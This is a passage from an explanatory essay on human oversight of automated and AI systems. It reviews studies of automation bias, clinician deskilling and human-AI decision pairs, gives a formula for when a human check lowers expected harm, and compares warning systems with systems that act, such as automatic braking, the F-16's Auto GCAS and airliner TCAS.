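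*Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification* compared doctors with and without help from the model DeepSeek-R1 as they used written scan reports to classify deposits in neck arteries. With the model's help, junior doctors made their most common error 21 times, down from 88, but they also changed a right answer to a wrong one in 33 of 800 readings (4.1%), mostly in borderline cases. A hospital would probably accept that trade, but it would miss the benefit if it measured only how often doctors caught the model's mistakes, and it would miss the harm if it looked only at an overall score.

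### Turning down good advice

In other studies, doctors gained little from an AI that was right. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* tested an AI that detects a dangerous narrowing of a heart valve from ultrasound measurements. The AI identified every severe case. Without it, cardiologists misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases in this selected group of patients, and their reporting changed little after they saw its advice. The most experienced cardiologists changed their reports least. Experience therefore seems to protect doctors from bad advice partly by making them less responsive to all advice.

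In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues tested 50 doctors on difficult cases and gave some of them access to GPT-4. Access did not significantly improve the doctors' reasoning, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors may have rejected good suggestions, and others may not have received any because they asked poor questions.

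### Losing the picture and losing the skill

A person who only watches a machine may not know enough about what is happening to take over from it, as *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued about industrial plants. An operator who controls a process by hand knows its recent history and can predict what it will do next, but one who has only been watching must work this out after an alarm has sounded, when she has least time. She is also out of practice, and the situations left to her are usually the hard ones because the designer has automated the easy parts.

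In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) used a navigation task to study how people lose track of a situation when they rely on automation. When an automated adviser failed, people who had understood the situation less well took longer to make decisions on their own. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the change from actively working through the information to passively receiving it. In that respect, a doctor who calculates a dose and compares it with the AI's is in a better position than one who reads the AI's proposal and clicks to approve it.

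Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs of skill loss among experienced doctors in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, published in The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology. Doctors at four Polish centres began using an AI that highlights possible growths during bowel examinations. The researchers compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

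This was an observational study of 1,443 patients, and a change in the patients or the workload could account for some of the drop. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill that took years to learn. Perhaps the doctors had become used to waiting for the highlight, a habit that might reverse quickly. Either way, they found fewer growths without the machine. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* sensibly recommends that professionals regularly practise without AI, as pilots do without autopilot, but Budzyń and colleagues did not test whether this would reverse the six-point drop.

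### An AI that slowly stopped working

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an AI starts well and then fails. They tested 48 participants in Germany, whom they call physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from what appeared to be an AI. The instructions gave its accuracy as 96%.

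In fact, the researchers had edited the advice so that it got worse. It was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as another clue that something was wrong. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own, while the other half had to answer first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's.

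The participants classified 81% of the sounds correctly in the first block. The AI got 90% right, so the participants must have overridden some correct advice. By the last block, their accuracy had fallen to 58%. The AI got none right in that block, so the participants clearly rejected much of its bad advice, but random guessing would have scored about 50%. In each of the last three blocks, they did better than the AI and worse than people judging the same sounds unaided.

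Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed. Average trust fell only slightly, from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Those who answered first became less confident in their unaided answers, although these were no less accurate than before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the machine.

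Real failures may be harder to spot than this one, which was unusually blatant because the AI declined within a single sitting, always in the same order, and was eventually wrong every time. But they may also be easier to spot, because the participants had no patient to examine and no other test results, and many had little experience. The study can't show how much of the final drop came from the mismatched pictures.

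### Does it help to judge first?

One popular remedy is to make reviewers form their own view before they see the machine's. The researchers expected this to protect people in the heart-sound trial, but there was no sign that it did. In the last block, people who answered first ended with 52% correct, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, that is weak evidence that answering first does harm. People who answered first finished below their own unaided level, so they changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

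In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had laypeople in Spain judge criminal cases from witness statements. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its assessment first judged less accurately than those who recorded their judgments before seeing it. The assessment could not have influenced the second group's recorded judgments, so the result is good evidence that early advice can distort a judgment, but weaker evidence that people will stand by a judgment once a machine contradicts it. Agudo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people chose healthier ingredients for meals. Those who chose before seeing advice followed wrong advice less often, though some still followed it.

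The independent answers might be more useful to the hospital than to the person giving them. In the heart-sound trial, participants' unaided accuracy held steady while the AI's accuracy collapsed, so the two would have disagreed much more often. Someone monitoring those disagreements could have spotted the fault even though most participants did not.

### Explanations, warnings and training

So far, explaining an AI's predictions has done little to help people catch its mistakes. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports on a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI predictions cut clinicians' diagnostic accuracy from 73% to 61.7%. With explanations, accuracy was 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. More specific information may work better. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes an experiment with 272 participants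 in which stating an AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but showing how it had performed on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was confident and wrong. For the dosing AI, the hospital would first have to find out how often it had been wrong about patients with failing kidneys, then tell the doctor.

Warning people about an AI's errors helps only partly. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked students to classify images of fictional tissue samples with a biased AI. Students who read that it was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its errors than students who read that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning also helped, but people who received it and used the AI still made more errors than people who had no AI. In *Check the box!*, a personnel-selection experiment, telling participants about system errors led them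 to check somewhat more but not to choose better applicants.

In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested something close to the awareness of automation bias that the EU's AI Act calls for. Training about omission and commission errors reduced the number of wrong instructions the students followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but had no effect on omission errors. A person who knows about the bias can check an instruction against her gauges, but when no alert comes, she has no instruction to check. The bank clerk has the same problem with the 99,950 payments that the AI did not flag.

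In that experiment, adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference, and neither did adding a second crew member. But the pairs shared one screen and one set of controls, so this isn't evidence against having two people check a result separately, as the AI Act requires for some biometric matches. The evidence on separate checks is mixed, at least for rare targets.

### Planting errors on purpose

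Airports test X-ray screeners with software that adds the image of a gun or explosive to the scan of a real bag. The software tells screeners at once if they have found a fake, and those who score too low must retrain. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked whether such planted targets also make people better at finding real ones. Students searched for a letter T among Ls, and only one display in ten contained a T. When the researchers added displays that all contained a T, and pointed it out afterwards, students found more of the Ts in the original displays, with hardly any extra false alarms.

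But the benefit was narrow. When students had to look for both a T and an O, planting one letter mostly helped them find that letter. A hospital that planted kidney-related overdoses might therefore train its doctors to catch those and little else. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that Wolfe and colleagues had tried several remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection. Those bursts also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

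Planted errors measure people's performance even if they don't improve it. Evans and colleagues suggest that their method could become a routine audit. A hospital could use it to find out how often its doctors actually catch errors, but it would need a reliable way to stop the planted doses before they reached a patient.

### Months on the job

Most of these experiments lasted no more than a few hours and contained far more errors than a useful product would. Three of ChatGPT's six recommendations in the Pakistani trial were wrong, as were 12 of the 40 mammogram suggestions in Dratsch's experiment. Reviewers who see one error a month might miss a larger share of them, as the radiologists did with rare cancers. But they might also learn over time which cases their system handles badly. Experiments this short can't show which effect is stronger.

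No one in the simulations risked a patient's life or a lawsuit. The radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues missed more cancers in what they took to be real work than in the laboratory, so higher stakes may not make people check more carefully. Real work also has interruptions and queues, as well as colleagues to consult and further tests to order.

Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* describes a large trial in British general practices in which an AI stethoscope did not significantly increase diagnoses of heart failure overall, mainly because many doctors did not use it consistently. Where doctors used it as intended, diagnoses were faster and more frequent, although those doctors or their patients may have differed in other ways. Laboratory studies can miss this kind of failure because they usually show people the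 AI's advice and require an answer for every case.

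## When does a human check lower the expected harm?

A human check lowers the expected harm when the errors it stops would have done more harm than the check causes by blocking correct outputs and taking time. This depends on the machine as well as the reviewer, so as the machine improves, a reviewer who used to reduce harm can start to increase it, even if she works the same way.

### Adding up the harm

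Take the hospital where an AI proposes doses of a blood thinner and a doctor approves or rejects each one. Six quantities matter:

- *e* is the machine's error rate, the share of its proposed doses that are wrong.
- *d* is the doctor's catch rate, the share of wrong doses she stops.
- *f* is her false override rate, the share of correct doses she rejects.
- *L* is the average harm from a wrong dose that gets through.
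- *M* is the average harm from rejecting a correct dose, for instance because the patient waits for her medicine.
- *D* is the harm from the delay that the review adds to each decision.

On average, the check averts *e* × *d* × *L* of harm per decision. It adds (1 − *e*) × *f* × *M* through false overrides, plus *D*. So it helps only if

*e·d·L* > (1 − *e*)*·f·M* + *D*

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposes a similar calculation for choosing whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It, too, weighs misses and false alarms by how bad each one is and how often failures happen.

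Suppose the doctor catches 30% of wrong doses and rejects 1% of correct ones. Suppose also that a false override does a quarter as much harm as a missed error, and that the delay does none. The table gives the results for 10,000 doses, with harm measured in units of *L*, the harm from one missed error.

| | AI wrong on 1% of doses | AI wrong on 0.5% of doses |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses proposed | 100 | 50 |
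| Wrong doses the doctor stops | 30 | 15 |
| Correct doses she rejects | 99 | about 100 |
| Harm averted | 30 | 15 |
| Harm added | about 25 | about 25 |
| Effect of the check | about 5 less harm | about 10 more harm |

Halving the AI's error rate halves the number of errors the doctor can stop. But it barely changes the number of correct doses, so she still rejects about 100 of them. With these figures, the check does more harm than good if the AI gets less than about 0.83% of doses wrong.

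The hospital should still want the better AI, because halving the error rate cuts total harm from about 95 to 60 with the doctor checking and from 100 to 50 without her. But the improvement also removes the safety reason for this particular check, since harm is now lower without it.

### Rejecting less, and rejecting cheaply

The break-even error rate is (*fM* + *D*) / (*dL* + *fM*). In the example, a doctor who caught every wrong dose would lower the break-even rate only to about 0.25%, because she would still reject 1% of the correct doses. A doctor who still caught 30% of wrong doses but rejected only 0.1% of correct ones would lower it to about 0.08%. When errors are rare, avoiding wrongful rejections can matter more than catching every mistake.

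*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves a related result. Any rule for combining two parties' predictions that is guaranteed never to do worse than the weaker party must, in effect, always follow the same party, unless more is known about how their predictions are related. The paper suggests that one way to collaborate is to have one party handle only the "obvious" cases. For the doctor, this might mean rejecting a dose only if she can point to a specific mistake, such as a kidney result the AI ignored.

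The hospital could also make false overrides less harmful. If a pharmacist rechecked every rejected dose within minutes, *M* might fall to a hundredth of *L*, and the original doctor's check would be worthwhile until the AI's error rate fell below about one in 3,000.

Delay raises the expected harm of a check. If reviewing each dose causes a delay a thousandth as harmful as a missed error, reviewing 10,000 doses adds as much harm as 10 missed errors. That is enough to make the check harmful overall even when the AI is wrong 1% of the time.

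The delay from a human check can also do more harm than the check prevents. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes the fire at Notre-Dame in Paris in April 2019. French fire alarms do not call the fire brigade automatically, to avoid false callouts. When the cathedral's alarm went off, an employee on his third day had to send a guard to look, and the guard climbed to the wrong attic. More than 30 minutes passed between the first detection and the call to the fire brigade. A false alarm would have wasted a trip by the fire brigade, but checking for one let the fire grow much larger.

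The formula uses averages, but a doctor is more likely to notice a tenfold overdose than a slight one. If she stops 30% of all wrong doses but most of the fatal ones, her check averts more than 30% of the harm. A hospital should therefore weight the catch rate by severity, especially where a rare catastrophe accounts for most of *L*.

### When people relax

So far the doctor has been equally careful whatever the AI's error rate. But a rational reviewer would look less closely as errors became rarer, since each look would be less likely to find one. Suppose a careful reading takes time that would prevent 0.002*L* of harm if she spent it on other patients. Ignoring false overrides, a careful reading prevents 0.003*L* of harm on average when the AI is wrong 1% of the time, so it is worth doing. At 0.5% it prevents only 0.0015*L*, so it would be reasonable for her to skim and spend the time on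 other patients.

The effect of skimming on safety depends on what else changes. If her catch rate drops to 15% and she rejects as many correct doses as before, she stops only seven or eight of the 50 wrong doses and still adds about 25 units of harm. If she approves everything unread, known as rubber-stamping, both *d* and *f* are zero, and the check only causes delay.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put less effort into checking statements when an AI was more confident about them. In an online experiment, participants saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true, then judged it themselves. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when it put the chance at 50%. The researchers estimated that this only modestly worsened participants' own judgments.

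A human check can become less effective when the AI is more precise. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) discusses an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications with AI help. Agarwal and colleagues report that a more precise AI reduced the recruiters' effort by nearly 40%, and that the recruiters made more accurate decisions overall with the less precise one.

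A human check may make other people less careful too. The AI's engineers might skip a test because a doctor will review every dose, or the hospital might buy a cheaper system for the same reason. Chiodo and colleagues warn of a "two-way deferral of responsibility", in which the reviewer relies on the machine while its designers rely on the reviewer.

If this raises the machine's error rate by a factor of *k*, the share of decisions with an uncaught error is *k* × *e* × (1 − *d*), compared with *e* if there were no check. Ignoring false overrides, the increase cancels the benefit of the check when *k* reaches 1/(1 − *d*). For a doctor who catches 30% of errors, this is about 1.43. The AI would propose 143 wrong doses instead of 100, she would stop 43, and 100 would reach patients, the same as with no check. With her false overrides from the example included, an increase in errors of about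 8% would be enough. For a reviewer who catches 90%, again ignoring false overrides, errors would have to increase tenfold. Other people's carelessness therefore cancels a reviewer's work more easily when she catches fewer errors.

Chiodo and colleagues warn of this effect but do not measure it. The opposite could also happen if engineers collected the doctor's corrections and used them to improve the AI.

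### What the reviewer can change

A reviewer's usefulness also depends on what she can do after noticing a mistake. Chiodo and colleagues distinguish three arrangements, using a program that plans a car journey as an example.

- Trivial monitoring: the program proposes one route, and the driver takes it or ignores it.
- Endpoint action: the program offers several routes, such as the fastest and the most fuel-efficient, and the driver chooses.
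- Involved interaction: the driver says that she wants to visit her sibling. The program asks when she must arrive and what she is bringing, and it may end up suggesting a train or a different day.

Under trivial monitoring, a driver who spots a bad route is left with no route. Similarly, a doctor who can only reject an overdose of a blood thinner prevents a bleed, but the patient still needs the drug. The formula assigns no harm to a caught error, which is realistic only if someone can quickly supply the right answer.

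Chiodo and colleagues model the human reviewer as an "oracle", a source of answers that a program can consult. They show that a program that can keep consulting an oracle can solve more problems than one that asks once at the end. They conclude that involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety and want the law to encourage it. But the more the person and the machine influence each other, the harder it is to establish afterwards who caused a mistake. The arrangement that gives a reviewer the most chances to prevent harm may therefore be a poor one for holding her accountable.

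The mathematics shows what is possible with an ideal oracle, and a tired doctor will achieve less. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge this difference. For example, twenty yes-or-no questions are mathematically equivalent to one choice among about a million options, but no person could manage that choice.

### Is the pair better than the machine alone?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI alone, and the two together did the same task. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is similar to sign-off.

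The human-AI pairs did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). When people were better than the AI, combining them improved on both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own by 0.54. Pairs did worse than the better of the two when choosing among fixed options, as a person does when approving a dose. They seemed to do better when creating something, such as a text or an image, but that gain was not statistically significant.

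Two of the experiments show how much the reviewer matters. In both, the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People identifying fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was four percentage points worse than the AI alone. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

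Results vary widely around these averages, and most of the systems predate today's language models. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of harm, because a missed error and a false override lower it equally. If the two were equally harmful in the dosing example, the doctor's check would stop being worthwhile once the AI's error rate fell below about 3.2%, instead of 0.83%. A check can therefore lower accuracy and still make patients safer if missed errors are much worse than false overrides.

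Trials with doctors and language models show a similar pattern. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and the AI each made a diagnosis, and the AI then wrote a comparison of the two. Clinicians with their usual resources scored 75%. They scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, while the AI alone scored 90%. There is no sign that the clinicians improved on the AI's results, though the trial doesn't establish that they made them worse, because the difference between the pairs and the AI alone was not statistically significant. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a later trial by Goh and colleagues on treatment decisions, in which doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it but took longer, and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone.

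In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had 101 US doctors write treatment plans for cases that general doctors had sent to specialists. The scoring gave more weight to errors that could cause severe harm. Help from GPT-5.4 improved the doctors' plans, but the plans still scored below many AI systems working alone, largely because the doctors left out good suggestions. With those suggestions included, the combined plans would have beaten both the doctors' and the AI's, so the doctors did have something to add. The omissions mattered, because most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in the AI systems' own advice were also omissions. In cases like these, *M* may be close to *L*.

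### Putting real numbers into the formula

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) contains enough detail to estimate a catch rate and a false override rate. In the study, 46 doctors in dermatology answered multiple-choice questions, saw the answer of an AI called CORA with its sources, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions.

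The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of those decisions. The doctors ended with the right answer in 31 of them, a catch rate of 34%. CORA was right in the other 644, but the doctors ended with a wrong answer in 67 of those, a false override rate of about 10%. CORA alone would have scored 87.5%, about five points more than the doctors scored with its help.

Giving the doctors the final say therefore lowered the expected harm only if following a wrong answer from CORA was at least 2.2 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That ratio seems doubtful for a diagnosis, because a doctor who rejects the right answer also ends up with a wrong one. It is more plausible for a bank payment or a dose, where rejection may cause only a delay.

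The doctors also caught CORA's errors far more often when they thought no source supported its answer. When their first answer was right and CORA's was wrong, they kept their own in 23 of 25 decisions if they thought no source supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did.

### Giving each case to a person or a machine

An organisation can let the AI decide some cases and give the rest to people, instead of having a person review everything. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) tested professional radiologists and found that AI predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. The researchers concluded that, unless this could be corrected, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, not to a radiologist with AI help. One of the researchers,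 Pranav Rajpurkar, and the physician Eric Topol have since argued for a clear separation of roles, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

The fact-checking experiment tested such a division. In the first stage, people did worse than the AI when it was confident and better when it was unsure. For example, when the AI gave statements a 50% chance of being true, people judged 62% of them correctly. In the second stage, the researchers let the AI decide whenever its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, and gave people the remaining statements along with the estimate. This division of work produced the right answer 74.9% of the time, compared with 72.3% when people decided everything with the AI's help and 73.3% for the AI alone. It also cut the time people spent by more than half. Hiding the AI's estimate from them made almost no difference, so nearly all the benefit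 came from dividing the cases well.

Agarwal and colleagues then estimated what would happen with a better AI if people responded to its estimates as before. With GPT-4o, the model in the experiment, giving people the final say raised accuracy from 73.3% to 74.1%. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they projected that it would lower accuracy from 86.4% to 83.0%. The formula predicts this reversal, but people might learn to defer more to a better model, which would reduce the loss. The best division of statements between people and GPT-5.6 Sol still gave people 13.9% of them, but this raised accuracy only to 86.7%.

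These participants were members of the public, and professionals may know more things that the AI doesn't. Combining independent judgments can also work better than having one party review the other. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups of doctors and AI models did better than either alone because they made different mistakes.

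### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence that a combination can work in practice comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on nearly 106,000 women randomly assigned to one of two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI first scored each mammogram for risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

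Screening with AI support found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under standard reading. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer (the specificity), so the formula's catch rate rose without an increase in false alarms. Fewer cancers came to light between screenings with AI support, 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, but that difference could easily be chance. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper.

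The AI directed the second radiologist to the mammograms where another look was most likely to find something. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a separate study, tested the trial's version of the software on past mammograms. The software gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found but only 45% of those that appeared between screenings, so the rest of that second group would have had just one reader.

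Radiologists still read every mammogram in the Swedish trial, and no group had the AI decide alone. The trial therefore shows that radiologists working with the AI did better than two radiologists without it, but not whether they did better than the AI alone would have. It also can't separate the benefit of assigning readers by risk from the benefit of the AI's help in detecting suspicious areas.

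Other screening programmes have divided the work differently. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when both radiologists had cleared it. The AI served as a check on the radiologists but could not overrule them.

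Any such division depends on the threshold. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a British study of Google's system, researchers used past mammograms to simulate replacing the second radiologist with the AI. Detection rose by 17.7% and reading time fell by 32%. But when they ran the AI at 12 screening sites without letting it affect patients' care, the new mammograms differed so much from the old ones that the researchers had to recalibrate its thresholds. A hospital that assigns readers by AI score would need to recheck its thresholds regularly, because if scores drifted too low, more cancers would go to a single reader without anyone noticing.

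## What happens when a machine acts instead of warning?

A machine that acts usually prevents more of the accidents it was built to prevent than one that only warns, because a warning helps only if somebody responds correctly and in time. Automatic car brakes and insulin pumps provide good evidence for this, and fighter jets provide some. But cars that steer continuously while a driver supervises seem so far to add little or no safety.

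Manufacturers have sold some of these devices in two versions, one that leaves the action to a person and one that acts if the person doesn't. Comparing the two comes closer to measuring how requiring a person to act affects safety than asking doctors to diagnose fictional patients does.

### Brakes that don't wait for the driver

A forward collision warning sounds when a car is about to hit the one ahead. It is non-agentic, since the car slows only if the driver brakes. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes itself, so it is agentic in a very narrow way. Most cars that have it also give a warning, so the driver has the first chance to respond.

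*Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017) compared police-reported crash rates in 22 US states between cars with these systems and similar cars without them. Jessica Cicchino works at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group. One of the systems braked at speeds up to 19 miles per hour without warning the driver first.

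| Change in crash rate | Warning only | Low-speed braking only | Warning and braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running into the car ahead | −27% | −43% | −50% |
| Running into the car ahead, with injuries | −20% | −45% | −56% |
| Another car running into it from behind | −13% | −12% | +20% |

Automatic braking prevented more front-end crashes than warnings did, especially crashes with injuries. The low-speed braking comparison is weaker than the other two because it was between Volvos and other makers' luxury cars.

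The bottom row matters because a car that brakes hard may surprise the driver behind, an objection the U.S. Chamber of Commerce raised to extra braking in Tesla's appeal. Suppose a group of cars without either system would hit 100 other cars and be hit by 100 others. By Cicchino's figures, warnings alone would cut the total from 200 to 160 (73 in front and 87 behind), while warnings with braking would cut it to 170 (50 in front and 120 behind). Adding braking would then prevent more front crashes, which it is designed to prevent, but slightly fewer crashes overall than warnings alone.

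That result is open to doubt because a warning about the car ahead can't do much to stop the car behind, except perhaps by prompting earlier and gentler braking. The 13% drop may mean that people who paid extra for warnings were already more careful drivers. The extra crashes from behind should also become rarer as more of the cars behind get automatic brakes.

PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and the US government, has much more data. *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, by Aukema, Berman and colleagues, reports the partnership's first results, from 2.4 million vehicles in crashes in 13 states. Cars with warnings and automatic braking ran into the car ahead 49% less often than cars with neither, and cars with warnings alone did so 16% less often.

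PARTS had no data on how far each car had travelled, so it used crashes in which cars were hit from behind as a measure of how much they were on the road. This helps correct for careful owners, but it assumes that the technology doesn't affect how often a car is hit from behind. If the effects in Cicchino's bottom row are real, the 49% should be about 39% and the 16% about 27%. Braking would still prevent more front-end crashes than warning, but by a much smaller margin.

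PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) covers cars up to the 2023 model year and again puts the reduction from automatic braking at 49%. For crashes with a death or serious injury, it was 42%. The analysis has no warning-only group because too few newer cars lack automatic brakes. Automatic braking can help only with dangers the system recognises, and it reduced crashes with pedestrians and cyclists by only 8.5%.

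Automatic braking isn't clearly better than warnings in heavy trucks. In *Effectiveness of front crash prevention systems*, an IIHS study of heavy trucks on US motorways, warnings reduced rear-end crashes by 44% and automatic braking by 41%. Professional drivers may respond to warnings more reliably than the average car owner. A loaded truck also takes a long way to stop, so braking at the last moment may achieve less.

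### Pilots who can't respond

Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of pilot deaths in the F-16 fighter, according to Air Force Magazine. The US Air Force tried six different warning systems, but the accident rate per flight hour did not change, said Amy Burns, who managed its research on automatic collision avoidance. A pilot who had passed out or lost his bearings could not use a warning. The systems also gave warnings too early so often that pilots ignored them or switched them off.

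In September 2014 the Air Force began fitting F-16s with Auto GCAS, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. It uses a digital map to compare the ground ahead with the path the aircraft would take if it pulled up now. When that path is about to meet the ground, the computer rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot.

The developers had pilots dive towards the ground to find out how much margin they preferred, and few wanted to come within about 1.5 seconds of the point where they would have to pull up. So Auto GCAS waits until only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds remain, too little time for the pilot to recover unaided.

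A warning can't wait that long, because the pilot needs time to notice it and react. It must sound while many pilots are still in full control and don't need it. A machine that acts can wait until almost every remaining case is an emergency, so in the terms of the dosing example, it makes very few false overrides. The developers made this a priority. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists their requirements in order as doing no harm, not interfering with the pilot, and only then preventing collisions.

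Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page credits the system, which the company helped develop, with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. One of the pilots was a student who lost consciousness in a hard turn and woke when the aircraft was already recovering. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that between 1992 and 2004 the Air Force lost 34 F-16s in the kind of crash the system is designed to prevent, and 24 people died.

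This isn't a controlled comparison. The fleet and its flying hours changed, and some of the 13 pilots might have recovered on their own. But an unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, so there is little doubt that the automatic recovery saved the student. The Air Force also still has a responsible person on board, since the pilot commands the flight as before and can switch Auto GCAS off.

### The collision over Überlingen

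Airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, which normally leaves the flying to the crew. When two aircraft come too close, their TCAS units communicate and instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend.

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 freighter with a crew of two were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over Überlingen, in southern Germany. According to Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots*, the air traffic controller noticed late and, 43 seconds before the impact, told the Tupolev's crew to descend. While they were complying, TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, told them to climb. On the cockpit recording, one pilot points out that the system says "climb", and another answers that the controller is guiding them down.

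They continued to descend. The controller then repeated his instruction, which may have confirmed their decision, according to a reconstruction by the aviation journalist David Learmount. They also ignored a second TCAS instruction to climb faster. The 757's crew had immediately followed their own TCAS instruction to descend. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would almost certainly have missed each other. They would probably also have missed if neither crew had followed it, because the Tupolev had descended more than 1,000 feet by the time of the collision and a 757 that stayed level would have passed above it. The danger arose because one crew obeyed a person and the other obeyed a machine. When several machines coordinate their actions, one person's override can make it dangerous for everyone else to follow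 the machines' instructions.

The international rules on how the crew should respond to TCAS were also ambiguous, according to German investigators cited in FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. The International Civil Aviation Organization has since clarified that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller contradicts it.

Many pilots still don't follow TCAS instructions. Drozdowski and Michalski examined radar data from nine million flight hours over Europe in *What's Going On Up There?* and classified only 38% of the instructions as followed. In 58% of cases, the pilots did not follow the instruction or flew the opposite way. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the alert, though pilots were still flying almost a third of the instructions incorrectly. FlightGlobal reports that compliance with plain instructions to climb or descend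 never exceeded 30%, and that 22% of the reactions were in the opposite direction.

EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic agency behind the study, concedes that it is "not well placed" to determine directly whether safety suffered. Mid-air collisions are so rare that pilots can disregard many instructions without anyone being hurt. The radar data do show that a rule requiring people to follow a machine does not guarantee that they will.

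Airbus offers a function that helps crews follow TCAS and, when the autopilot is on, flies the manoeuvre for them. This should make responses more consistent. However, *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) found in an earlier experiment that an automatic response increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced it for "crossing climbs", in which an aircraft must climb through the other's altitude. Training pilots also improved compliance, while changing the traffic display made no significant difference.

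### Pumps that adjust the dose

People with type 1 diabetes have to take the insulin their bodies don't make. If they take too much, their blood sugar can fall dangerously low, often at night, when an alarm may not wake them. Many wear an insulin pump and a sensor that tracks their blood sugar. The sensor can sound an alarm, or the pump can change the dose automatically.

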